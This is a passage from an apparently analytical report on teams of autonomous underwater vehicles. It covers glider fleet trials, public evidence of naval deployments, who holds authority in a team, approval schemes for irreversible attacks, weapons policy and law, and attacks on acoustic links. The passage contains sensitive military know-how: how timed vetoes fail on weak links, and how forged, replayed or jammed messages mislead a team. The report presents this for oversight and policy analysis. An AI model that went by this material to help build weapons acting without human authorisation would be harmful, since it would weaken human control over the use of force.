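The fleet's sampling score fell when the spacing broke down and rose again after the change of direction. This suggests that good spacing improved the data, but no uncoordinated fleet sampled the bay at the same time for comparison. People made that change, so the recovery is evidence for the software and its supervisors together.

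### How often people stepped in

The Slocums used 14 patterns in 24 days, or one every 41 hours on average. The longest lasted 4.1 days and some lasted less than a day. People changed the pattern for several reasons:

- currents had stopped gliders or pushed them together
- a glider had joined the fleet, sprung a leak or lost the use of its rudder
- scientists wanted more measurements above an underwater canyon, or around an eddy that was moving offshore.

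In 2003 the project had a Real-time Operation Committee, and Princeton University (2004) lists ten presentations to it that August. Later, the scientists worked from their home institutions and used a shared website to discuss and vote on changes. They could also test a pattern by simulating the gliders in forecast currents. Before moving one track offshore, they worried that a glider would be swept out of the area, but two forecasts suggested it would stay in the area, and it did.

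Leonard and colleagues call the pattern changes the only human interruptions to an otherwise automatic system. But operators also switched two of the Slocums to manual control after leaks, and the Sprays relied on people more than the Slocums did. An experienced pilot adjusted the timing of the Sprays' turns, because a person could make reasonable short-range forecasts of the current from the gliders' own measurements.

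Human judgement didn't always help. For two weeks, a strong current kept pushing Spray gliders out of the western corner of the area. The ocean models hadn't predicted the current and still failed to reproduce it after two gliders had measured it. The whole team discussed the problem but found no solution until the current weakened.

### What carries over to a naval team

These glider experiments are useful evidence for navies because they took place in real currents, lasted for weeks, and had their errors and failures published. Most of the anti-submarine trials described earlier lasted only hours or days, or have few published figures. Several of the lessons from the gliders don't depend on what the vehicles are looking for.

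The Spray gliders worked for 44 days, which shows that a fleet can stay at sea for longer than a month. But three of the six Slocum gliders had a leak or a rudder failure, and the operators brought all six in by 23 August because they feared more leaks. A naval team on a long mission should expect to lose vehicles and have a plan for redistributing their work.

The lessons about currents apply to naval gliders, but less to propeller-driven vehicles, which Paley and colleagues say travel at 1–3 m/s. Replanning from shore can also work for naval vehicles, as long as they can surface and their task changes slowly. At 0.32 m/s, a Slocum glider covered about 3.5 km between surfacings, or 5% of its track, so a plan a few hours old was still useful.

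But a submarine at 10 knots covers about 55 km in three hours, more than the length of the study area. Unlike an eddy, it can also react to the gliders. The two gliders were evenly spaced on a track that took about 62 hours to lap, so one of them passed any given point roughly every 31 hours. That is frequent enough for measuring temperature, but a submarine crew that knew the pattern could time a crossing to stay as far from both gliders as possible.

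These experiments came closest to tracking a target on 23 August 2003, when a single glider followed a drifting buoy. The buoy averaged 7 cm/s and transmitted its own position about every half hour. The glider still had trouble following it, partly because each plan relied on a two-hour forecast of the buoy's movement and partly because of a software bug. Fiorelli and colleagues suggest following the buoy's recorded path instead, with a delay of around two hours, during which the submarine would have travelled 37 km.

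Civilian gliders also don't need to stay hidden. Six Slocums surfacing every three hours would surface 48 times a day in total, each time sending a satellite transmission that could reveal them. Surfacing less often would make their navigation less accurate. Leonard and colleagues put the error in a glider's dead reckoning at 10–20% of the distance travelled, which is 350–700 m after three hours but 2.8–5.5 km after a day.

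Nobody tried to jam the gliders' links. During one pattern in 2006, a satellite interruption stopped a single glider. Its spacing error rose sharply, then fell below 30% after it started moving again. This suggests that gliders can recover from a brief accidental interruption, but an adversary could block several gliders' links at once and keep them blocked.

The gliders also provide almost no evidence about coordination by sound, since the computer ashore relayed all the information one glider needed about another. The 2025 tests of submerged teams, in Utah and off La Spezia, involved only a few vehicles, and it isn't clear whether the eleven gliders at REPMUS that year exchanged any messages with each other.

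Finally, mistakes in Monterey Bay did little harm, and people could correct them. A poor plan led to redundant measurements or a glider off its track, and operators could usually send new waypoints at the next surfacing. The pair that didn't recover after the change of direction got another plan. A naval team can't undo a sonar ping that revealed it, or a weapon released at the wrong contact, three hours later.

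## How far have navies taken underwater teams beyond research trials?

Several navies have put single underwater vehicles into service, and some have demonstrated groups of them at exercises. But as of early October 2026, none appears to have shown publicly that it routinely operates a team whose members coordinate by sound. Most of the evidence comes from press releases and trade news, which contain few error figures of the kind the Monterey Bay scientists published.

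### Single vehicles in service

Malyasov (2025), in *US Navy receives first Dive-LD drone submarine*, reported that the American company Anduril had delivered its first Dive-LD to a US Navy squadron. The vehicle weighs about three tonnes, costs around $2.5 million before sensors and has a top speed of 7 knots, according to *Iran Captures Anduril 3D Printed Underwater Drone*. Iran had captured one by 10 September 2026, when Naval Today published *Iran captured a Dive-LD*. The US said that the vehicle had malfunctioned and "was essentially dead in the water for more than a day". Either its operators knew this at the time and didn't recover it before Iran did, or they had lost track of a vehicle that could only drift.

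Some vehicles now carry weapons, though neither of the following cases is evidence that vehicles can work together. *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K.* (Trevithick, 22 September 2026) reports that a British vehicle called *Excalibur* fired an American Mk 48 torpedo. Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* credits Ukraine with the first successful strike on a submarine by an underwater drone, at Novorossiysk in December 2025.

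### Mixed teams in Europe

SABUVIS II, short for Swarm of Biomimetic Underwater Vehicles, was a four-year project of the European Defence Agency, which runs joint military projects for EU members. Poland led it, with Germany, Portugal and Slovenia. The agency's *EDA project develops technology for underwater drones to move in swarms* (2026) gives the budget as €3.7 million, or about €230,000 per country per year, which is a research budget. *Sabuvis II project*, from Łukasiewicz – PIAP, the Polish institute that worked on it, describes the aim as a demonstrator, so the project's end in February 2026 did not mean that any navy had a team ready for service.

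Biomimetic vehicles swim like animals, which can make them quieter and save energy. Each national group built its own model, designed to work with the others, according to the University of Ljubljana (2026). The Slovenian group's navigation combined sonar with three-dimensional charts of the coast. *Sabuvis II*, from the university's ViCoS computer-vision laboratory, describes planned formations in which lead vehicles handle navigation. This should make the other vehicles simpler and cheaper, but it also makes them dependent on the leaders.

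The agency says that mixed teams held formation, exchanged data reliably and adapted their missions in demonstrations in Poland, Germany and Portugal, the last during the REPMUS exercise of September 2025. It doesn't give the distance or the share of messages received. Off La Spezia two months later, reception fell sharply with distance, so a link that is reliable for a tight formation could be almost useless for a team spread over a kilometre.

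The agency also says that one vehicle's failure no longer puts the mission at risk, because another compensates. That is plausible for a vehicle that carries one of several identical sensors. Losing a lead vehicle would be more serious unless another could take over its navigation. The agency doesn't describe a trial in which a leader dropped out.

Defense-Aerospace's *European Navies Test Undersea Drone Technology in REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger Trials* (2025) describes another team at REPMUS in more detail, but doesn't link it to SABUVIS II. Six Quadroins, small vehicles made by EvoLogics, searched for mines together. Some swept assigned lanes while others went to suspected objects and filmed them. The vehicles divided the work, but people seem to have made many of the decisions. The roles were part of the design, and industry sources said that data from a swept lane went ashore, where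 a person or a system set priorities before the team received its identification tasks.

A surface craft called Sonobot served as the gateway. According to GIM International, it can lower an acoustic antenna, send position corrections to submerged vehicles and relay their data to an operator ashore. Full sonar images are impractical to send by sound, so the Quadroins presumably either surfaced to use a radio link or sent short contact reports. At the same exercise, Janes saw a larger vehicle, Greyshark, raise a radio mast from just below the surface. A mast avoids the slow acoustic link, but an adversary could see it or detect its transmissions.

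Defense-Aerospace also lists a few mishaps, which such coverage rarely mentions. A British vehicle overheated, two Sonobots collided and halted a demonstration, and a fishing boat struck a French vehicle. The exercise involved more than 260 systems, including the eleven gliders in JASCO's account, so the list is probably incomplete.

A larger European project, SWAT-SHOAL, has €25 million to combine crewed and uncrewed craft for tasks including mine warfare and "collaborative engagements". Fraunhofer FKIE's *The SWAT-SHOAL project selected under 2022 European Defence Fund* announces these aims but reports no results.

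### An American network that is still a plan

On 3 February 2026, NIWC Pacific, a US Navy research centre in San Diego, published *Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems (NEREUS)*, a request for software that would create an underwater network by adding routing to acoustic modems the Navy already has. These modems currently provide mostly point-to-point links, so the sender has to reach the receiver directly. With routing, a seabed sensor could report a contact to a distant gateway through whichever vehicles were in between.

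Using existing modems should make the network quicker to field, but routing can't make the individual links faster. Each relay also uses channel time, and every vehicle has to keep track of which neighbours it can reach. That information goes out of date as the vehicles move, and updating it uses more channel time.

The Navy wanted mature technology and gave companies 16 days to respond. It plans laboratory and sea tests. A Navy spokesperson didn't immediately reply to DefenseScoop's questions, according to *Navy eyes extended subsea network to link up its arsenal* (2026), and there appears to be no public record of a contract or trial since. The request suggests that in early 2026 the Navy had no network of this kind that it considered good enough, at least outside classified programmes.

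### A carrier for smaller vehicles

In March 2026 the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Anduril's Dive-XL for CAMP, a project meant to produce extra-large underwater vehicles quickly. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*, says the Dive-XL can hold up to three payload modules, which can contain smaller vehicles. New Atlas' *US Navy picks robot sub “mothership” to unleash underwater drone swarms* names two possible payloads, a vehicle called Copperhead and a seabed sensor called Seabed Sentry.

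Anduril said it would carry out a long-range demonstration within four months of the contract award, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU, Navy tap Anduril to prototype Dive-XL autonomous submarine* (2026). If the award came at about the same time as the announcement, the deadline was around mid-July. By early October, there was no public sign that the demonstration had been held or cancelled. The Navy could have held it without announcing it, so Anduril may have missed the deadline, but this isn't proven.

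Anduril's record so far is about endurance. ASDNews' *DIU and US Navy Select Anduril for XL-AUV Program* (2026) reports the company's claim that its underwater vehicles have covered 42,355 km in 6,752 hours, an average of 3.4 knots. New Atlas reports that Dive-XL has spent 100 hours submerged over ten days and has a range of 2,000 nautical miles. At 3.4 knots, 100 hours would cover about 340 nautical miles, so the full range under water probably remains untested.

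To run a team, the carrier would have to release the smaller vehicles at a known position, stay within acoustic range or give them another gateway, and either collect them or leave them behind. Even a successful long-range voyage wouldn't show that it could do this, and none of these accounts describes Dive-XL doing it with a group of vehicles.

Kongsberg and Oceaneering are competing with Anduril in CAMP, which they joined to work on concepts and design. Baird Maritime reports that the pair expected to deliver their design in the third quarter of 2026, and that the programme has two other competitors.

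### Simulated attacks in the Pacific

In the October 2026 exercise Maritime Big Play Pacific, off California, an uncrewed surface craft called MARS launched several Arowana underwater vehicles, which made simulated attacks on surface targets beyond the horizon. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* appears to be the companies' own account. It describes "repeated successful runs" and says the companies combined and demonstrated their systems within 48 hours, after initial planning.

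The number of vehicles is weak evidence of coordination. Several Arowanas could each have received a target and a starting time before launch and exchanged no messages afterwards. They could also have run one after another, more like a series of torpedoes than a team, without facing the difficult problems of sharing tracks and reallocating targets.

A second demonstration paired an Arowana with a small aircraft that divers can release underwater. The aircraft surfaces, flies towards a target and relays information to the Arowana. MarineLink describes this largely as a concept, so it is unclear how much of the sequence the companies carried out, or whether the Arowana was submerged when it received the information.

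### Surface craft that listen

The British government's defence innovation agency is paying to test a quieter way to follow a submerged vehicle. The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes the plan. A 12 m uncrewed boat would carry several four-foot sailing craft to an area and release them to listen for acoustic messages from *Excalibur*, the vehicle that later fired the torpedo. Sea trials had not begun when the article appeared.

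Several receivers in different places should be more reliable than one. If each of five receivers independently had a 40% chance of decoding a message, the chance that at least one decoded it would be 92%. The benefit would be smaller if the receivers missed messages for a shared reason, such as *Excalibur* lying in an acoustic shadow.

As described, the supervisor could learn where *Excalibur* was and whether it was working properly, but couldn't reply through these craft, so an order to stop would need another route. *Excalibur* would also have no way to confirm which reports had arrived. It could repeat each report several times, but every repetition would give an adversary another chance to hear it.

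### A record in a swimming pool

In August 2026, researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China ran 116 TH-618 vehicles together for about 34 minutes. Guinness World Records recognised the group as the largest underwater drone swarm. Engadget, citing the university and the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the vehicles moved through a series of formations without human intervention. Each vehicle is about two feet long and steers using a smartphone camera.

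The pool measured 50 by 20 m. If spread evenly at one depth, the vehicles would have been about 3 m apart, close enough to see their neighbours in clear water. They covered about 490 m in the 34 minutes, an average of 0.24 m/s. Avoiding collisions in such a crowd is an achievement and could be useful for inspecting a pipeline in clear water.

The record run provides almost no evidence about coordination by sound, because the vehicles reportedly relied on vision alone. With the 3.8 s time slots calculated earlier for a team 1.5 km across, 116 vehicles would need more than seven minutes for each to transmit once, so the entire run would have allowed only four complete rounds. The pool also had no tides or murky water to push the vehicles apart or hide them from each other.

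### What navies don't publish

The table shows how little is public about the four groups that have actually run.

| Team and setting | Vehicles | Link between vehicles | What they decided | What a supervisor could see | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABUVIS II, field trials in three countries | No figure | No details | Formation and changes to the mission | No details | European Defence Agency |
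| Quadroins, mine exercise off Portugal | Six | No details | Unclear, with roles set by design | Search data sent ashore | Defense-Aerospace |
| Arowanas, exercise off California | "Multiple" | No details | No details | No details | MarineLink, apparently from the companies |
| TH-618s, swimming pool | 116 | Cameras, no messages reported | Route changes and collision avoidance | No details | Engadget, second-hand |

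The best recent description of an operator's screen comes from a test of fixed sensors rather than a team of vehicles. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a company press release, describes a harbour-defence test in which a seabed sonar detected an intruding underwater vehicle and a Navy operator saw the track "seconds later". Anduril claims that the system consistently detected and classified such vehicles, but gives no false-alarm rate. Fixed sensors don't have to estimate where they are or find each other, so a moving team would probably give its supervisor an older and less certain picture.

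None of the four accounts in the table gives packet loss or the number of failed runs. Only Engadget's mentions human intervention, and it reports none during the record run. Without the number of attempts, "repeated successful runs" could mean four successes in four attempts or four in forty. Even four in four would be statistically compatible with an underlying failure rate of about one in two. At REPMUS, people also reviewed results daily and decided whether to repeat runs with different software settings, so a successful run may have followed several bad ones.

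This lack of public information is not evidence that the teams don't work. A navy that published the distance at which its messages fail would help its adversaries, and a company has commercial reasons to leave out bad results. Classified work may well be ahead of public work, but its modems face the same physical limits underwater, and the public evidence can't show how large any lead is.

Failures are also more likely to become public when someone outside the programme witnesses them. The Dive-LD's malfunction became news once Iran had the vehicle. If the Navy had recovered it first, the public might never have heard of it. A count of reported accidents therefore can't be used to work out a failure rate, even for vehicles already in service.

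These accounts also don't explain whether a vehicle that has lost contact should wait, surface, return or continue, or whether it could still carry out a simulated attack. The European Defence Agency (2025) acknowledged a "lack of common regulations and safety procedures" for uncrewed maritime systems and is leading work on guidance. Individual navies may have strict rules that they keep secret, so the lack of public information doesn't show whether their vehicles can attack without approval.

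## Who has authority in the team: a leader, the peers or a human?

Permission to attack is only one part of authority over a team. "Control" usually covers four separate powers:

- assigning tasks, such as sending vehicle B to inspect contact 7
- changing the plan, such as leaving one channel and searching the next
- declaring what a contact is, such as a mine or a rock
- permitting an irreversible act, such as destroying the mine.

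Different people or machines can hold these powers. In Monterey Bay, a computer assigned the gliders' waypoints and people changed the pattern. When a navy says that a human controls a team, this may be true of only one of these powers.

The table shows how many messages each arrangement would need in a team of five. It assumes that everyone is in range, no messages are lost, every vehicle acknowledges an order, and each message takes 4 s. It doesn't include the time a human needs to think.

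| Power | Human | Lead vehicle | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign five tasks | 11 messages, 44 s | 9 messages, 36 s | 10–25 messages, 40–100 s |
| Change everyone's plan | 6 messages, 24 s | 5 messages, 20 s | 10 messages, 40 s |
| Declare what a contact is | 7 messages, 28 s | 6 messages, 24 s | 10 messages, 40 s |
| Permit one vehicle's irreversible act | 3 messages, 12 s | 3 messages, 12 s | 5 messages, 20 s |

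A human or leader assigns tasks by collecting status reports and sending out one list, while peers hold an auction of two to five rounds. To agree on a plan or a contact, peers exchange a proposal or report, four votes, a result and four acknowledgements. A vehicle that needs permission asks for it, then either receives and acknowledges one answer from the human or leader, or collects four votes from its peers.

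Getting a decision from a human therefore takes at most two more messages than getting one from a leader, and permission for an irreversible act takes no more messages from a human than from a leader. The main drawbacks of involving a human are the time they take to decide and the team's dependence on the link to the supervisor.

Speed usually matters most when assigning tasks, because a mistake only wastes travel. A leader is fastest, and its log contains both the reports and the resulting list, but the team loses its coordinator if the leader fails. A human's log also contains both, but a human depends on the gateway. Peers can carry on after losing any one vehicle, though finding out why B went to contact 7 may require the logs of all five.

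When the plan changes, the main danger is that only some vehicles receive the new one. A human or a leader can number each version, so a vehicle can tell which is newer. Peers can do this too, but two groups that have lost contact might give different plans the same number. An order from a human also leaves a record on the ship or ashore, even if no vehicle returns.

The evidence needed to classify a contact is hard to send over an acoustic link. A track takes seconds, but a compressed sonar image takes many minutes. A human supervisor or lead vehicle that receives only the track is mostly endorsing the classification made by the detecting vehicle. A vote among peers helps less than it seems to, because five vehicles running the same software on the same data will probably make the same mistake. Whoever decides, the detecting vehicle should keep the image so that someone can check the decision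 later.

A leader is a more dangerous single point of failure if it can permit irreversible acts, because one software fault could release every vehicle to act. If five vehicles decide by majority vote, three would have to be wrong. If only a human can permit these acts, a broken link prevents them, and the record shows who approved any that go ahead.

### Who holds the powers in real designs

In the Utah fleet, the lead vehicle has limited authority. It decides whose turn it is to report, but Durrant and colleagues load each follower's waypoints into that follower's own mission planner. During a dive, the human can change the plan only by aborting it.

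The beacon described earlier, by Rypkema and colleagues, gives the operator more choice. The operator uses a rotary switch to choose one of four signals, which the beacon repeats every second. Each signal selects a behaviour assigned before launch, such as circling the beacon, sweeping along a line, holding a formation, or returning to the surface. A vehicle changes behaviour once it has identified the same signal three times in a row. The operator can also move the whole team by moving the beacon.

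In September 2018 trials in Boston's Charles River, all three vehicles identified each new command within a few seconds of one another. The beacon repeats each command constantly, so a vehicle that misses one copy soon receives another. But the receivers could detect the beacon only up to about 316 m away, and the operator could change the plan only to one of four options set before launch.

Vehicles can also follow local rules, without a leader or a vote. *Boundary Control Behaviors of Multiple Low-cost AUVs Using Acoustic Communication* (Tarnini, Iacoponi and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that keep each vehicle inside a circular fence around a beacon. A vehicle outside the fence turns by a fixed angle each time it receives a new range to the beacon. If the range has grown by more than it did the time before, the vehicle turns the other way. With a 100 m fence and ranges of 102, 106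 and 109 m, the growth has slowed from 4 m to 3 m, so the vehicle keeps turning the same way. With ranges of 102, 105 and 109 m, the growth has increased from 3 m to 4 m, so it reverses its turn.

They tested this rule in simulation, in a pool with artificial currents, and in the ocean. They also tested a rule for circling the beacon, and a more complex method that estimates the beacon's direction and allows fences of other shapes. No vehicle gives another an order, and each vehicle's own log of ranges is enough to explain its turns. The people who place the beacon and set the radius control the plan. A fence like this could keep a team inside an approved area without a supervisor, but it relies on the beacon, because a vehicle that has left the area makes no new correction until it receives another range.

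NATO's trials have mixed human and machine authority. They used the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer (CATL), which the Royal Military Academy's *Workshop* page describes as a standardised framework for collaboration between different uncrewed systems. At Dynamic Messenger in 2022, the operations centre ashore sent the anti-submarine network new high-level tasks through CATL. LePage reports that in the mine trials at the same exercise, one machine used CATL to task another. A vehicle called MUSCLE searched for mines with sonar and classified its detections on board, and a smaller vehicle, BIONDo, received orders to identify them. LePage doesn't say whether a person could block those orders or who confirmed the identifications.

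Janes reports that a broader NATO standard, STANAG 4817, began with high-level command and later grew to cover reporting and tasking by individual vehicles. A common format makes it easy for a person or a vehicle to send an order, but each navy still has to decide which orders its vehicles will accept from a machine.

The auctions in the 2017 trial off La Spezia came closer to sharing authority among peers. Costanzi and colleagues describe two nodes that ran auctions at the same time, so task allocation didn't depend on a single auctioneer.

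### When the leader falls silent

If the Utah fleet's lead vehicle failed, the status requests would stop. Durrant and colleagues describe no rule for replacing the leader. The simplest rule would be a ranked list, loaded before launch. Vehicle 2 would take over if it missed five reports in a row from vehicle 1, and vehicle 3 would take over if vehicle 2 also went silent.

This requires no messages, but vehicles can mistake lost reports for the loss of the leader. With a report every 40 s, mistaken takeovers would be as common as the needless stops calculated earlier. There would be nearly four a day at 70% reception, and at 15% reception the first would come after about six minutes on average.

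The team would then have two leaders. If vehicle 4 can hear both, vehicle 1 might send it towards contact P while vehicle 2 sends it towards contact Q, and it would turn round every time an order arrived. One remedy is to number each period of leadership and include the number in every order. Followers obey the leader with the highest number they have heard, and an old leader steps down when it hears a higher number. This ends the conflict once messages get through, but until then the team can still have two leaders.

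To prevent it, the team can give the leader authority that expires:

1. The leader asks the others to confirm it. In a team of five, it needs two confirmations, which make a majority with its own vote.
2. Each vehicle that confirms promises to support nobody else for 200 s from the moment it answers.
3. The leader may give orders for 200 s from the moment it asked. Because it asked before anyone answered, its authority runs out before their promises do.
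4. A vehicle that wants to take over also needs a majority. Because majorities overlap, it can't get one until the old leader's authority has expired.

The vehicles' clocks have to run at nearly the same rate, which is easy for a few minutes. The disadvantage is that a healthy leader on a poor link will often lose its authority, leaving the team without a leader until a vehicle wins a vote. That probably outweighs the benefit for routine tasks, where having two leaders mostly wastes time, but it is worth accepting for irreversible acts.

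A leader's orders can also remain in effect after it goes silent. Suppose a supervisor permits vehicle 1 to order one sonar ping, and vehicle 1 then goes silent. If vehicle 2 inherits the permission, the team may ping twice, because vehicle 2 has no way to check whether vehicle 1 has already used it. A successor could safely inherit the task list, but it should have to request any single-use permission again.

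### Prior approval, approval on request and a timed veto

A supervisor can permit an irreversible act in three ways. With prior approval, the supervisor decides before launch that the team may, for example, ping at any contact inside a given area before 18:00. With approval on request, a vehicle asks for permission and waits until it is granted. With a timed veto, the vehicle announces its plan and goes ahead unless it receives a refusal within a set time.

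Prior approval needs no link at the moment of action, but it works only if the supervisor foresaw the situation, and cancelling it requires a message that may not arrive. Approval on request works only if the request and the answer both get through before the opportunity has gone. A timed veto also depends on two messages arriving in time, the vehicle's announcement and the supervisor's veto, but if either fails, the vehicle acts anyway.

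The table shows how often a vehicle under a timed veto would go ahead with a planned act when its supervisor would object. The vehicle and the supervisor each send one, three or five copies of their message before the deadline, and reception is equally good in both directions. The burst column assumes the same acoustic shadows as the earlier abort example, with each shadow blocking the whole exchange.

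| Copies each way | 70% reception, independent losses | 70% reception, losses in bursts | 15% reception, independent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 45% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% | 69% |

Under approval on request, the same percentages apply to the opposite mistake. A bad link leaves the vehicle idle although the supervisor would have said yes, whereas under a timed veto the same link lets the vehicle act without authorisation.

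The vehicle also learns little from silence on a bad link. Suppose the supervisor would object to one plan in ten, and the announcement and any veto are each sent three times. If 15% of copies arrive, hearing no veto reduces the chance of an objection only from 10% to 8.6%. At 70% reception with independent losses, it falls to 0.6%. So silence is good evidence of consent only if the vehicle has other evidence that the link is working. Starting the countdown after the supervisor acknowledges the announcement would help, but a veto could still get lost. The vehicle should have an explicit yes, either at the time or before launch, for any act that nobody can undo.

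The military objection to waiting for human approval is that the team can lose the target or the vehicle in the meantime. If each side repeats its message every 40 s until it gets through, a request and its answer take just under two minutes on average when 70% of messages are received, and nearly nine minutes when 15% are. A submarine at 10 knots covers about 600 m in the first case and 2.7 km in the second, not counting the time the supervisor needs to decide. The exchange may also reveal the vehicle, and an adversary could block the link to paralyse a team that always waits for approval. Costanzi and colleagues expect human monitoring to decrease as trust in these systems grows.

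This objection is serious when the target is moving, but much weaker for a mine, which will probably still be there in an hour. Saving an uncrewed vehicle is also a weaker reason to act than saving a crewed ship. Even when the team can't wait, that doesn't mean silence should count as consent. Prior approval also lets the team act immediately, and it requires a person to decide in advance where, when and against what the team may act. The remaining problem is how far the situation may change after that decision.

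### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. The 2012 version, as quoted by the American science-policy group FAS, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition is nearly the same. The 2012 version also listed degraded communications among the causes of failure.

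The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, and those on uncrewed craft may not select new targets when communications fail.

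These rules fit prior approval and approval on request reasonably well. A weapon under a timed veto would be harder to classify. It resembles what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operator can step in and stop an attack. But if most vetoes never arrive, the operator can rarely do so.

Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials to work through and a working group on autonomous weapons. It also reports that an official called the revision "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

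The 2023 text was still current in June 2026, when US Senator Ruben Gallego described it as the core policy since January 2023 (Gallego, 2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had just ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim of the update, as quoted by Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force.

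The update was due on 3 September, but as of late November there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 version is the latest public text. A newer one may exist, and anyone planning a mission would need to check.

### What the UN talks have produced

More than 100 states want a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites The Guardian. They failed to start negotiations at the conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

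The convention's members decide by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the US did not support binding rules either. The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. A group of government experts will draft it and can recommend whether it should become binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026).

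Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are hard to predict and that existing rules leave too much unclear. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It points out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

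Russia has argued in earlier rounds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, while the US has preferred voluntary standards. The argument for relying on existing law is that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A treaty would also need to define "autonomous weapons", and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the term has no settled meaning. Both sides can accept that existing law applies, but they disagree about whether it is specific enough.

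The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could affect underwater teams more than single vehicles. Each vehicle may follow fixed, thoroughly tested rules, but the result of an auction or a vote can depend on which messages arrive. Whether that would make a team "unpredictable" under a future treaty is an open question.

### Who is responsible for a joint decision?

Existing law requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. If a submerged team is out of contact, its commander has to take most of those precautions before launch.

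Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The US and Russia are not parties to the statute, but customary international law has a similar rule.

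This rule assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which a vehicle can't do. The more direct question is probably whether the commander's own decision to send this team to this area, with these limits and a link this unreliable, was lawful and reasonable. A commander who knew that most abort orders would fail would struggle to rely on the power to abort as a precaution.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a group makes the decision. Suppose vehicle A detects a contact, B classifies it as a hostile submarine, the team votes three to two to attack, and C fires. If C alone is the weapon, it looks semi-autonomous because it attacked a target it didn't select, but no human selected the target either. If the whole team is the weapon, it selected and attacked a target without further human intervention, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

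The second reading seems more sensible, but the definition doesn't specify where a weapon system ends. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from detection to attack should count as one weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. An official review would then have to cover how the vehicles behave together, which separate tests of A, B and C could miss. It would be hard to decide what to leave out, since a seabed sensor that contributed one contact might also count as part of the weapon.

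The vehicles may also belong to different countries. At Dynamic Messenger in 2022, 30 systems from 11 institutions shared a command network. If A, B and C came from three navies, one commander might have approved a search, another classification, and the third an attack on targets the team had confirmed. Each commander could then truthfully say that their own vehicle had stayed within its approved limits.

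Naming one commander before launch for all of the team's irreversible acts would close much of this gap, however the vehicles reach their decisions. That person would need to know every navy's limits, have the authority to keep any vehicle out of the team, and have a way to tell which vehicles had contributed to a decision.

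## Can an adversary mislead the team through its acoustic links?

Rules about who may give orders work only if vehicles can recognise a genuine order. JANUS, the open NATO standard for acoustic messages, does not by itself let them do so. Its original design had no built-in security, according to *Towards Secure and Interoperable Underwater Acoustic Communications* (Hamilton, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) and *Authenticated Encryption for Underwater Communication* (Petrović, Téglásy and Katsikas, 2022). Each packet has an 8-bit checksum for detecting accidental errors, but anyone with a compatible modem can calculate the right checksum for a message of their own.

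An adversary can also do harm without forging an order:

| Interference | Main harm | Would the team notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked messages | Positions, maps and tracks go out of date, vehicles duplicate tasks, and the supervisor loses contact | It notices the silence, but may blame an acoustic shadow |
| Replayed or delayed messages | Wrong ranges, old target positions, obedience to cancelled orders | Yes, if each message has a protected time or counter |
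| False identity | False bids, orders or claims to be leader change who does what | Rarely, without authentication |
| False ranges | Position estimates shift, and the map shifts with them | Only if the error is large |
| False contacts | Tracks of targets that don't exist draw vehicles away | Often not, because the sonar did hear something |
| Captured vehicle with valid keys | Any of the above | Only from its behaviour |

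Delay is especially harmful to one-way ranging, because a message that arrives a tenth of a second late makes its sender seem 150 m further away. Auctions are vulnerable to false identities because the highest bid wins. One false bid can make every vehicle drop a contact, which then goes uninspected until the assignment expires.

False contacts enter through the sonar rather than the modem. At GLINT10, the vehicle followed an artificial echo from a device below a ship, as the experimenters intended. The vehicle itself sent the reports about that echo, so no check on the sender would have exposed a decoy.

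An adversary can exploit a team's safety rules by blocking its messages. If vehicles stop after missing five renewals of permission, as in the earlier example, 200 s of jamming stops all of them. Dini and Lo Duca (2012), in *A Secure Communication Suite for Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks*, describe a different response from a European surveillance project, one that suits a harbour better than a covert search. Vehicles that lose contact follow simple movement rules that bring them closer to the site they are guarding, and if the jamming lasts, they can surface and use radio.

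### A false position that spreads

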